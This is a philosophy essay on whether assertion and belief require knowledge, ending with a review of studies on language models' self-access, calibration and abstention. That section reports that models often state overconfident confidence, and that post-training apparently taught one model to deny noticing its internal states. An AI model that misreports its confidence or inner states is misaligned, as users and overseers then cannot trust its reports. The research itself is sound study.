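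Lasonen-Aarnio also has to explain why it seems so natural to say that Suzy no longer knows the color. One explanation is that the warning makes it *unlikely*, given Suzy's evidence, that she knows it, and that we confuse this with her not knowing it. But this doesn't fit every case. Suppose a man puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws a ball and puts it back ten thousand times, and it is red every time. Most people would say that he no longer knows there is a black ball in the bag. But he learned this by looking, and the draws cast no doubt on that method.

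Lasonen-Aarnio prefers an explanation that covers both cases. People usually come to know things by managing their beliefs reasonably, so whether a belief is reasonable is a good rough test of whether it is knowledge. The test fails in the rare cases where an unreasonable belief is still knowledge.

### What dispositions people can have

Many philosophers think that the knowledge norm needs supplementing because it depends on facts that people may have no access to. They propose adding norms that depend only on a person's own perspective, such as her beliefs or evidence, an approach Lasonen-Aarnio calls perspectivism. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this misidentifies the problem, since people can't always keep track of their own perspectives either. On her rival view, feasibilism, the problem is that people are limited in the ways they can choose, act and believe.

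Ideally, a climber would be disposed to double-check her knot whenever she had tied it wrongly and never otherwise, so that she caught every mistake and wasted no time. But no human climber can have this disposition, because if she could tell which knots to check, she would hardly need to check them. She can be disposed to check every knot, some knots or none, and checking every knot is the safest. When her knot is fine, the check turns out to have been unnecessary, but she was still right to be disposed to make it. Similarly, Jones can't be disposed to trust his clock except when it has stopped.

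Lasonen-Aarnio compares feasible dispositions by how well they would do across a range of relevant cases. The best result is knowledge and the worst is a false belief, with suspended judgment and merely true belief in between. A belief is reasonable if it manifests dispositions that are among the best.

She doesn't assign definite values to these results, but some invented ones show how the comparison works. Let knowledge be worth 1, suspended judgment 0 and a false belief −10. Suppose that people who trust clocks like Jones's gain knowledge 99 times in 100 and a false belief the other time. Their average score is

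> 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89,

which is better than the 0 they would get by never trusting a clock. Now suppose that when people ignore warnings like Suzy's, they gain a false belief nine times in ten and keep their knowledge the other time. Their average is

> 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9,

and they would do much better to suspend judgment. The calculation favors Jones's disposition over Suzy's, although she has knowledge and he doesn't.

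Because the comparison is only with feasible alternatives, even the best disposition available to someone may not lead to knowledge. A victim of massive deception has no humanly feasible way to learn about her surroundings, but her beliefs may still manifest dispositions as good as anyone's. Feasibility also depends on the speaker. Lasonen-Aarnio has human cognitive limits in mind, and a language model may have quite different ones.

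The account handles Bertrand easily, because he could have asked someone how long the drive takes. Jones is a harder case, because he could have checked a second clock. Doing so is well within human cognitive limits, and people who always did it would make slightly fewer mistakes. To avoid criticizing Jones, we have to say either that his disposition was close enough to the best one or that the time and effort of checking also matter. Both answers are sensible, but they imply that how careful a speaker should be depends partly on what is at stake, so that it is worth double-checking a climbing knot but usually not the time.

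### Blame without a broken norm

Most philosophers accept that people sometimes break a norm without deserving blame. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can also deserve blame without having broken any norm. Her title refers to prescriptive judgments, which are about what people ought to do or may do, and hypological judgments, which are about their responsibility, including whether they deserve blame or praise.

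If a knowledge norm governs belief, what a person ought to believe depends on what she knows. According to Lasonen-Aarnio, blame and praise depend on the quality of the dispositions the person manifests. What a person knows and how good her dispositions are can vary independently. Suzy deserves some blame for a belief that the knowledge norm permits. A victim of massive deception may deserve praise, and not just an excuse, for beliefs that the norm forbids. This blame may be milder than moral blame. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that frustration, for example, might be an appropriate response to bad reasoning even if resentment is not.

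She argues for the same separation in ethics. James diverts a runaway trolley from 500 trapped workers onto Paul, whom he hates, only because he wants to see Paul die. With so many lives at stake, James does what he ought to do, but he still seems to deserve blame for it.

If James deserves blame only for his motive, and people deserve blame only for doing what they ought not to, then morality must forbid acting from bad motives. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this prohibition would sometimes conflict with the rest of morality, because in some situations nobody could do the right thing from a good motive. For instance, someone who promised to return a book may be unable to tell that a trickster has swapped the covers. If she hands over the book that looks right, she breaks her promise. She could keep her promise only by deliberately handing over what she took to be the wrong book, which no one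 with good motives would do.

Lasonen-Aarnio's reason for not adding a norm that requires reasonable belief is similar. Suppose someone's evidence strongly supports a falsehood, and they can't help having some attitude to the question. The only reasonable attitude is to believe the falsehood, but the knowledge norm forbids it. If reasonableness were also required, they would break a norm whatever they did. Lasonen-Aarnio would rather say that reasonableness affects how we should evaluate people and whether we should blame them, but isn't itself required.

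Williamson accepts such conflicts. He treats the derived norms as norms in their own right, so he can say that Suzy complies with the primary norm but breaks the tertiary one, since someone disposed to believe only what she knew would normally have heeded the warning. He can then keep the principle that people deserve blame only when they break some norm, a principle Lasonen-Aarnio has to give up.

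Williamson's approach seems less problematic for assertion than for belief, because Suzy, like Smith, can avoid a conflict by saying nothing. But conflicts return if good speakers must also be forthcoming. Lasonen-Aarnio describes a sceptic who suspends judgment about almost everything. He never breaks the knowledge norm for belief, but he deserves no praise for this, and perhaps some blame, because he could easily know so much. Similarly, someone who refused to give directions even to his own street would never break the knowledge norm of assertion, but he would not help anyone who was lost. A requirement to be helpful would therefore have to come from another norm.

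### One assertion and the disposition behind it

Williamson's comparison with a simple communication system, which carries signals from a sender to a receiver, helps explain why these cases can leave us with mixed feelings. The failure is local if noise spoils a particular signal in a good system, and global if the system is too prone to noise. A system that hardly ever receives any signals has also failed globally, although it seldom receives a wrong one.

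The right signal can arrive by accident. If lightning strikes twice, the first strike may wipe out the signal and the second may happen to produce an identical one. The receiver then gets noise that matches the original signal. Williamson compares true belief without knowledge to this noise. Jones's belief about the time is an example, a local failure by someone whose general way of forming beliefs works well.

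The mathematician whose colleagues wrongly reject her valid proof is in the opposite position. If she still knows the proof is valid and announces her theorem, the assertion is a local success, but her habit of ignoring well-qualified critics is a global failure. Williamson points out that she couldn't have had this success without a habit like this, because if she had taken expert criticism as seriously as she should, she would have stopped believing the proof was valid. He uses Lasonen-Aarnio's phrase "unreasonable knowledge" for cases like hers.

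Sometimes being a good speaker makes it certain that one will break the knowledge norm. A scholar writes a long book, checks each of its thousands of statements with great care, and warns in the preface that the book is bound to contain errors. Either the warning is true and the book contains an error, or the warning itself is false. So she has asserted at least one falsehood, which she therefore doesn't know, even though she has strong evidence for everything in the book, including the warning. She could have avoided this by leaving out some statements, but she had no good reason to leave out any particular one.

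Whether the local or the global assessment matters more depends on what one wants from the speaker. Another mathematician who wants to build on the new theorem needs it to be true, and it is. If he is deciding how much to rely on her next announcement, he should also consider how she responded to her critics.

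## The objection that an excuse is not enough

Williamson's account of excuses explains why nobody should blame Jones for telling someone the time from a stopped clock. Schechter argues that it fails to explain something more important, that Jones *ought* to say it is 2:05. If someone asks him the time and he has no reason to be uncooperative, he can be criticized for not answering. An excuse can show that he deserves no blame for answering, but not that he should have answered. If my car breaks down on the way to the airport, I have an excuse for not collecting my friend, but nobody thinks I ought to have left him there.

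Schechter's objection relies on three requirements for an account of Jones's excuse:

1. It should explain why Jones ought to answer, and not only why he is blameless.
2. It should explain why this "ought" is as strong as it would be if he knew the time.
3. The excuse should be of a kind that also applies to other norms, not one invented for assertion.

He thinks it is difficult to meet all three at once.

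### Where the obligation to answer could come from

A defender of the knowledge norm could say that Jones's excuse removes the blame, while something else, such as politeness, requires him to answer. Schechter replies that "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" would be just as polite as telling the time. Politeness also doesn't explain why it would be good for Jones to tell the time to a stranger who hasn't asked him but is looking frantically around for a clock.

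A norm of helpfulness covers both cases, but Schechter has doubts about adding a separate norm. If helpfulness explains why Jones should speak, it may also explain the evidence for the knowledge norm, and the knowledge norm would then be unnecessary. In addition, the most plausible defense of the knowledge norm derives it from a purpose of assertion, such as sharing knowledge. That purpose also seems to give Jones a reason to speak, since answering questions like this tends to spread knowledge. Schechter therefore expects that whatever excuses Jones also explains why he ought to answer.

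Williamson's tertiary norm might do both. Under this norm, people should speak the way someone would if she were disposed to assert only what she knows. On its own, it never requires anyone to say anything, because the knowledge norm doesn't either. But a helpful person with that disposition would tell the time in Jones's situation. So the tertiary norm and a norm of helpfulness together imply that Jones ought to tell it too.

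Schechter thinks this "ought" is too weak. Williamson himself says that derived norms usually lack the full force of the norms they come from. Breaking a promise, for instance, is much more serious than failing to do what a promise-keeper would do. Jones could have a twin whose situation is the same except that his clock is working. Twin Jones knows the time, so his obligation to answer doesn't depend on a derived norm, and it should be stronger than Jones's. But Schechter thinks the two men are under exactly the same pressure to answer.

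Schechter makes the same point with a case in which passers-by ask Smith for directions on three successive days. Smith knows the way on Monday and Wednesday, but not on Tuesday, when Benefit Street is closed. Schechter says that refusing to give directions would be equally bad on all three days, and bad in the same way. On Williamson's account, Smith's obligation should weaken on Tuesday and recover on Wednesday.

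Williamson might reply that Smith didn't know the way on Monday either, because the street could easily have been closed. But Schechter can change the example so that months separate the three days and the closure has a cause that isn't random.

### Two senses in which Smith ought to answer

A better reply is to separate how much criticism someone deserves for refusing from how bad the refusal is. Suppose Smith can't be bothered to help and says nothing on any of the three days. He shows the passer-by the same indifference each time, so he deserves the same criticism. But on Tuesday his directions would have led to a closed street, so his silence helps the passer-by. It is hard to believe that Tuesday's refusal is as bad as the others in every way.

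We make the same distinction outside speech. Suppose George expects a medicine to save his sick dog, but it is toxic. If he were too lazy to give it to her, we would criticize him as much as if it had been the right medicine. We still wouldn't conclude that it was the right thing to give her.

On this reply, "ought" has one sense that depends on the facts and another that depends on the speaker's evidence. In the evidential sense, Smith ought to give directions on all three days, and the "ought" is equally strong each day because his evidence is the same. In the factual sense, he ought to give them only on Monday and Wednesday. Because the distinction applies to medicine as well as to assertion, it meets Schechter's third requirement.

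The reply also suggests that the weakness of the tertiary norm matters less than Schechter thinks. The knowledge norm forbids some assertions but requires none, so even Twin Jones's obligation to answer comes from helpfulness. So a derived norm only has to explain why, given Jones's evidence, the knowledge norm gives him no reason to keep quiet.

This works well for Smith but less well for Jones, whose answer is true and useful. Helpfulness seems to favor his answer even in the factual sense, and only the knowledge norm counts against it. A defender of the norm has to say that Jones has a weaker case for speaking than Twin Jones, although their listeners leave at the same moment with the same true belief. If assertion is for sharing knowledge, the cases differ only in that Twin Jones's listener comes to know the time and Jones's does not. But Schechter doubts that this difference matters,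 and the reply gives him no new reason to change his mind.

Another of Schechter's examples may help the defender. Robinson believes through wishful thinking that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa. Someone asks him whether there is life anywhere other than the Earth. Schechter says that Robinson ought to answer that there is life on Europa, although he admits that few philosophers would agree. If Schechter is right, people can be obliged to assert things they have no good evidence for. We could then infer little from an obligation to answer about what makes an assertion epistemically good, and Jones's obligation would be weak evidence against the knowledge norm.

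Schechter instead suspects that no norm is specific to assertion, and that speakers should say whatever is most helpful in the context. This would also explain why a physics tutor may knowingly tell a student something that is not strictly true, if the qualifications would confuse the student.

### Excuses that reflect well on the speaker

A related complaint is that "excuse" sounds too negative for someone like Jones, who did everything right from his own point of view. In *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, Boult illustrates this with an example from Marcia Baron. A colleague assures her that nobody blames her for not doing a certain job, because she had just given birth. If the job was never hers, she will want to say so rather than accept the excuse.

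Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, argues that philosophers who complain in this way underrate excuses. They often reason that someone who forms a false belief because of a vivid hallucination has done better than someone who is brainwashed. Since they think the brainwashed person has an excuse, they infer that the hallucinating person must have a justification. Littlejohn prefers to say that the brainwashed person is exempt, because her rational capacities are not working properly. An excused person's capacities do work, and we excuse her only because she used them well. For example, a slip excuses someone who was taking reasonable care, but not someone who could have expected to slip and took no precautions. Littlejohn concludes that "rationality and reasonableness are the mark of the excusable, not the justified."

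He supports this with the case of a woman who uses force against an abusive partner because her evidence suggests that her life is in danger. If the threat was not real, she may lack a justification. But it would be degrading if her only other defense were that she was like an infant or a mentally ill person. She needs a defense that lets her admit she lacked sufficient reason while maintaining that she responded rationally to her situation.

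Littlejohn also argues directly that rational conduct isn't always justified. Suppose a norm requires people to act if a condition holds, and forbids it otherwise. The condition holds, but a woman has excellent evidence that it doesn't, so it is rational for her not to act. If whatever is rational were justified, she would be justified in not doing what she must do, which Littlejohn considers contradictory. One could avoid the contradiction by denying that genuine norms ever depend on conditions people can be rationally mistaken about, but that would rule out almost every norm, including norms about one's own pains and beliefs.

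Littlejohn's argument is mainly about belief, but it also applies to Jones's assertion. It explains why we think well of Jones without supposing that he complied with the norm. It doesn't fully answer Schechter, because admiring how Jones reached his decision is different from thinking that he ought to have made it. To explain that second judgment, a defender of the norm still needs something like the evidential sense of "ought".

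Boult agrees that an excuse can be to someone's credit, but thinks that complying with Williamson's tertiary norm isn't enough to earn that credit. Suppose Bill has promised you some money, and you and Mary are perfectly disguised as each other. Bill gives the money to Mary, as any promise-keeper would have done in his place. But he does so only because he feels like it, and would have done so without the promise. He complies with the tertiary norm by accident and deserves no credit.

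Requiring that Bill generally keep his promises would exclude too many people, such as someone who has only just begun to reform. Boult instead requires speakers to exercise a competence when they do what a compliant person would do. Competences include innate abilities, such as good eyesight and memory, and acquired virtues, such as open-mindedness. Jones exercises a competence when he reads the clock, and so does the small child who mistakes a fake apple for a real one.

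Boult admits that there may be no moral counterpart to an excuse based on good eyesight. This is awkward if, as Schechter requires, excuses for assertions must fit a general account of norms. Boult answers that we shouldn't expect ethics and epistemology to match completely. He could perhaps concede less by saying that an excuse requires competence at following whichever norm is in question, since people who reliably keep their promises have a competence too.

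### Failures the speaker could not detect

In *Knowledge and Attributability*, Boult later gives critics of the knowledge norm an argument that doesn't depend on blame, so defenders can't answer it by appealing to excuses. It uses a weaker kind of responsibility that David Shoemaker calls attributability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values or cares about, so that we can judge her character by it. For example, a psychopath who cheats an elderly woman out of her savings may lack the capacities that make resentment appropriate. We can still judge him callous, so the cheating is attributable to him.

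Boult proposes that if a person does what a norm forbids, but doing so is not attributable to her, we have good but inconclusive reason to doubt that she has violated the norm. In his main example, Susan is playing a game in which she drives around a course trying to run over lifelike dummies. Sources she knows to be trustworthy have told her that no real people are on the course, but a man has sneaked in, and she runs him over. We would think no worse of Susan's character. She may owe the man's family an apology or compensation, but Boult thinks this is because she caused something terrible, not because she violated a moral norm.

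Boult explains the verdict by a condition on attributability. An action is attributable to someone under a certain description only if she is in a position to know that she is doing it, or is at fault for not being in that position. A doctor who kills a patient because she never reads new research is therefore still responsible. But Susan wasn't in a position to know that she was running over a person, and Smith wasn't in a position to know that he was asserting something he didn't know. Giving directions is attributable to Smith, but asserting without knowledge is not. Boult presents the argument for norms of belief and intends it to apply to assertion as well.

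The condition seems too strict. Brown's woman with the peanut sandwich is in a Gettier case, so she isn't in a position to know that she is giving the allergic child peanuts, but her act still tells us a great deal about her character. Boult might repair the condition by requiring only a reasonable belief, and Smith would still fail to meet it.

A more serious difficulty is that some people clearly violate norms in ways that aren't attributable to them. Brenda broke the rules of her baking contest because of a mislabeled packet, not because of anything in her character. Boult can reply that his principle gives only a defeasible reason for doubt, and that the contest's written rules defeat that reason. No written rule settles Smith's case, so some doubt remains. But the principle raises the same doubt about undetectable violations of every other unwritten norm. If Srinivasan is right that,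 for every norm, people sometimes can't tell whether they comply, critics who rely on this principle will face that doubt about their own norms too.

### Saying what should be done

Jones and Smith are both victims of misleading evidence. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, describe speakers whose evidence isn't misleading and who are simply close to a boundary. They use Williamson's anti-luminosity argument, which usually helps defenders of the knowledge norm, to argue against it:

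1. If someone should do a certain thing for certain reasons, she can properly say, for those reasons, that it is the thing to do.
2. Someone can be in this situation without being in a position to know that it is the thing to do.
3. So someone can properly assert something that she isn't in a position to know.

The phrase "for certain reasons" excludes people who make a good decision by luck, such as someone who buys the right insurance because a toy fortune-teller recommended it.

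In their main example, the Prime Minister of Indalia, an imaginary country, rightly decides to go to war to stop an enemy from killing his own citizens. The decision is a close call. She explains her reasons in a speech and concludes that the thing to do is to go to war. Her conclusion is true, but she doesn't know it.

This could happen with a statistical estimate. Suppose that going to war is the thing to do only if the Prime Minister knows that the enemy has killed at least 7,000 people. He has killed 10,000, and her estimate is accurate to within 3,000 either way. She therefore knows that he has killed at least 7,000, and war is the thing to do. But for all she knows, the true figure is exactly 7,000. If it were, she would know only that he had killed at least 4,000, and war would not be the thing to do. So she doesn't know that war is the thing to do. Maitra and Weatherson point out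 that this happens more often when people's information is less precise, and that in war it happens all the time.

In support of the first premise, they imagine an adviser whose only job is to tell the Prime Minister when she violates a norm. If the knowledge norm were correct, the adviser would stay silent while she ordered the invasion and gave her reasons, and would object only to the last line of her speech. In a less dramatic example, Raj has correctly worked out that his business should buy flood insurance, though the case for buying it is only slightly stronger than the case against. If his partner Nik asks whether they should buy it, the knowledge norm would require Raj to say he doesn't know, even if he is on the phone buying it at the time.

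A defender could answer that the Prime Minister has more options in speaking than in acting. She must either go to war or not, but she can do something other than flatly assert her conclusion or stay silent. Maitra and Weatherson consider having her say she *believes* war is the thing to do. They find this weaselly and argue that anyone who says "I think that *p*" usually asserts *p* as well. But she could say that it was a very close decision and that she has decided on war. She knows both things, and saying them seems a frank way to end the speech. In *Norms of Assertion and Expressivism*, an earlier paper about the same case, Weatherson thinks such endings are worse than the plain conclusion.

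Excuses are less useful here than they are for Jones. Maitra and Weatherson imagine that the Prime Minister later discusses the speech with Williamson and the political philosopher Michael Walzer. She agrees with Williamson that her belief isn't safe and that she therefore doesn't know that war is the thing to do. When Walzer asks whether it is the thing to do, she says yes. If her answer seems proper, the reason can't be that she is unaware that she doesn't know, because she has just admitted it. Defenders of the norm have to say that her answer to Walzer is improper, which is at least easier to accept than the same verdict on the speech.

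In his earlier paper, Weatherson also explores a way to keep the knowledge norm. People who call something the right thing to do may be expressing approval rather than asserting anything, in which case the norm doesn't apply. He sets out the argument for this view but doesn't believe its conclusion.

In their joint paper, Maitra and Weatherson tentatively suggest replacing the knowledge norm with a rule that one may assert *p* only if one should act as if *p* were true. Acting as if they should buy insurance just means buying it, so Raj may say that they should buy it whenever that is true. But he may not then say that there will be no flood this year, even if there won't be, because acting as if that were true would mean not buying insurance that they should buy. The knowledge norm forbids both statements.

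### Criticism without blame

Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion*, defend the knowledge norm by separating criticism from blame. Their example is the card game Uno, in which players must call "Uno" when they play their second-to-last card. A player who doesn't is open to criticism, and another player can say, "You didn't call Uno!" But she is blameless if a more important norm required her to stay silent, if she couldn't control what she did, or if she didn't know she was breaking the rule. The last two excuses work only if the lack of control or the ignorance is itself blameless.

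Kelp and Simion argue that it makes sense to criticize people even when they are blameless, because other players may copy their mistakes, and pointing the mistakes out stops them from spreading. Their account of ignorance also covers small children, who can be blamelessly unaware that they are breaking the knowledge norm because they have no concept of knowledge. They therefore have a general answer to Gerken's complaint that defenders of the norm invent excuses as they need them.

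Kelp and Simion then argue that the supposed counterexamples support the norm. If someone criticizes an Uno player for not calling "Duo" one card earlier, she can reply "So what?", because there is no such rule. Suppose Williamson looks out of the window, mistakes foam from a film set for snow, and says that there is snow outside. If someone tells him that it is only foam, he can't reply "So what?" He should say something like "Sorry, I didn't know that." Kelp and Simion make the same point about Wendy, who correctly says that she has just passed a barn, unaware that the area is full of fake ones. She can't reply "So what?" to the criticism "You don't know that!"

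The example of the snow supports a norm of truth just as well as a norm of knowledge. Wendy's case is better evidence for a knowledge norm, but a norm of reasonable belief may explain it too. Once she hears about the fake barns, she no longer has good reason to believe that she saw a real barn, so she can't simply repeat her claim. A fairer test would be to tell Jones that his clock has stopped but that it really is 2:05. It would be a bit rude for him to reply "So what?", but "Well, I was right, then" seems reasonable, and he has little to apologize for.

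### Better and worse assertions

Schechter's objection has force because the knowledge norm seems to forbid something that Jones should do. *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion* (Ichikawa 2024), a critical notice of Kelp and Simion's later book *Sharing Knowledge*, highlights a distinction that may help. Prescriptive norms set out what people must or may do, and evaluative norms set out what makes something good or bad of its kind. Williamson's version of the knowledge norm is prescriptive because it uses "must". An evaluative version would state only that an assertion is better, as an assertion, if the speaker knows what she says.

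On the evaluative version, Twin Jones's answer is better than Jones's, but it doesn't follow that Jones should have kept quiet. This version is therefore compatible with Schechter's view that the two men have equally strong obligations to answer. It also allows the Prime Minister to end her speech as she did, although a conclusion she knew to be true would have been better. Maitra and Weatherson accept something like this. They think that knowledge is a virtue in an assertion, but that "not every absence of virtue is a vice", just as being funny can make an assertion better without every unfunny assertion being defective.

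Other philosophers have weakened the norm in similar ways. Weatherson compares it to the norms of good play in a game. A quarterback who throws to a receiver surrounded by five defenders plays badly but breaks no rules. It can even be right to play badly, as when an adult plays checkers with a four-year-old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, Jonathan Adler says that a *proper* assertion requires knowledge but a *warranted* one requires only full belief.

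Defenders of the knowledge norm would concede a lot by accepting the evaluative version. Jones would no longer need an excuse, because he would not have broken a rule. The defenders would also have to explain why "You don't know that!" sounds like an accusation, when nobody is expected to apologize for giving directions that weren't funny. Perhaps an assertion without knowledge is defective but not forbidden, like the heart that can't pump blood in Williamson's example. Knowledge would then be more than an optional virtue, but it would still be an open question whether a particular speaker should have said nothing.

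## How well language models can tell what they know

A language model would never break the knowledge norm if it abstained whenever it didn't know the answer. To do that reliably, it would need good self-access, the ability to detect and use facts about its own internal states, including whether it knows an answer.

Researchers have no direct measure of knowledge, so their experiments mostly test whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Being right is an imperfect substitute for knowing. Jones did not know the time when he read it correctly from a stopped clock, but these experiments would count his answer as a success. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) points out that a signal tracking only correctness would favor true conclusions reached by bad reasoning. Agolli also says that no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether a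 model's reasoning was sound.

Self-access also has three parts, which can be inconsistent with each other. A model may contain an internal signal that differs between its right and wrong answers, it may state how confident it is, and it either answers or abstains. For example, the signal could indicate that an answer is probably wrong while the model says it is certain and then abstains.

### Signals inside the model

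In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own answers were true and found, as Agolli reports, that the models could judge this with some reliability. They also trained an extra component to estimate the probability that a model knew the answer to a question. Models further trained on human feedback seemed badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when it gives its answer an 80 percent probability. But Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that this problem went away once the researchers adjusted a single setting, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The models Kadavath and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

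Agolli describes a later experiment by Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 for one model and one set of questions, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. So the model contained information about its errors that its own assessment didn't reflect, which may affect whether it has an excuse for them. However, classifiers trained on one set of questions did poorly on others, so they may have learned something about a type of question rather than a general sign of error.

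A simpler signal is the probability a model gives its chosen answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured this in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It answered 63.7 percent correctly. Its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.90, but the researchers had to make the probabilities much less extreme to match how often the model was right.

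### What models can report

It is hard to tell from conversation alone whether a model can detect its own states, because its training data are full of people describing theirs and it may be imitating them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by inserting a known state into the model and checking whether the model reports it.

For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed text in capital letters. He subtracted its activations for a control text and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. He then told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In one successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported noticing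 the thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, did best of the Claude models that Lindsey tested. But even they succeeded on only about 20 percent of trials, and only when he injected the concept at the best layer and strength.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model was evidently checking its earlier internal states as well as rereading the text. But those states can mislead it, as a mistaken inventory misled Maria.

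*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection experiment with open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Before post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, Gemma claimed to notice an injected thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. After post-training, it raised no false alarms on the standard prompt, but it noticed only 10.8 percent of fairly weak injections. When the researchers removed the part of its activations that makes it refuse requests, it noticed 63.8 percent of the injections and raised false alarms 7.3 percent of the time. Their explanation is that post-training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. If so, a model's failure to report a state is only weak evidence that it can't detect that state.

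The confidence that language models state can also be unreliable. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four open models solve math problems step by step and state their confidence after each step. The models had 7 to 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current models. Theron identified errors in 2,017 of 15,200 attempts and used a stronger model to find the first wrong step in each. At that step, average stated confidence ranged from about 95 to 99.9 percent, depending on the model. Stated confidence scored between 0.500 and 0.561 at distinguishing wrong steps from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance.

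Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 10 percent and let the models continue. They corrected the mistake 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the stated confidence was 95 percent. So the models could often repair an error once something prompted them to doubt it, but they seldom expressed doubt on their own. The same change at a correct step made them abandon good reasoning and reduced the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. A low stated confidence seems to make a model reconsider what came before it, whether or not it was correct.

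Models' reports of their reasons are more informative but still imperfect. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked GPT-5-mini and three other models to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in safety, efficacy and other attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model based on their earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. But the language models named the attribute that best explained their choice, according to the statistical model, only 61 percent of the time. Errors in the statistical model may account for some of the mismatches.

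### Whether models act on their confidence

Even if a model can't report its confidence accurately, its confidence may still affect what it does. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions again with the option to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. The probability it had assigned to its answer in the first round affected whether it abstained about ten times as much as the question's difficulty did. When that probability was about 77 percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

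Abstaining made GPT-4o's answers only slightly more reliable. Of the answers it still gave, 69.1 percent were right, compared with 63.7 percent before. Abstaining also removed more right answers than wrong ones. Right answers fell from 63.7 to 30.0 percent of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 36.3 to 13.4 percent.

To test whether confidence *causes* models to answer, the researchers changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between the model's activations on questions where it was much more confident in an answer than in abstaining and its activations on questions where the two were close. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions raised its confidence, and subtracting it lowered its confidence. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of these questions at the lowest setting and 7.0 percent at the highest. The researchers attributed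 about two-thirds of the effect to the change in confidence itself and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. A model can therefore become far more willing to answer without knowing any more.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would score zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least

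> λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, for example, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent likely to be right. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions that they usually got wrong. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence on this exam was 51 percent, but its decisions agreed with the formula only 19 percent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

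Wang and colleagues also applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. All ten models would have scored better this way on Humanity's Last Exam, so their stated confidence contained useful information that their decisions didn't reflect. But all ten would still have scored below zero, the score for never answering. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, stated an average confidence of 89 percent, about 50 points too high.

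Moon's experiments help explain why GPT-4o abstained so readily in Kumaran and colleagues' tests while the models in Wang and colleagues' tests almost never did. Moon tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and told them to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" increased this to 91 percent. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than to the threshold.

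The prompt's wording matters for larger models too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) shows that GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72.2 to 34.6 percent when the researchers removed the cautionary language from the prompt. With either prompt, though, models abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong than on those they would have got right, in all eight combinations of model and question set. The wording seems to have a large effect on how often a model abstains, while the model's confidence affects which questions it abstains on. The same experiments suggest caution about stated confidence, which was generally a better predictor of whether a model would answer than of whether its answer was right.

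Poor self-access can't be the only reason models handle thresholds badly. In one test, Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Larger models do better but are far from perfect. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon reports, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent all four scored worse than if they had never answered. Moon also notes that when Kumaran and colleagues set the threshold at 10 percent, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions, even though a blind guess among the four options would have been right 25 percent of the time.

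If a model's decisions and its reports rely on different information, it isn't obvious that the decisions should always follow the reports. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can be disposed to ignore only misleading warnings, but Agolli thinks an AI agent might be able to. Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable evaluator warns that the reasoning behind each is defective. The warning is right in 900 cases. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving up either scores zero. An agent that always heeds the warnings scores 0, and one that always ignores them scores −800.

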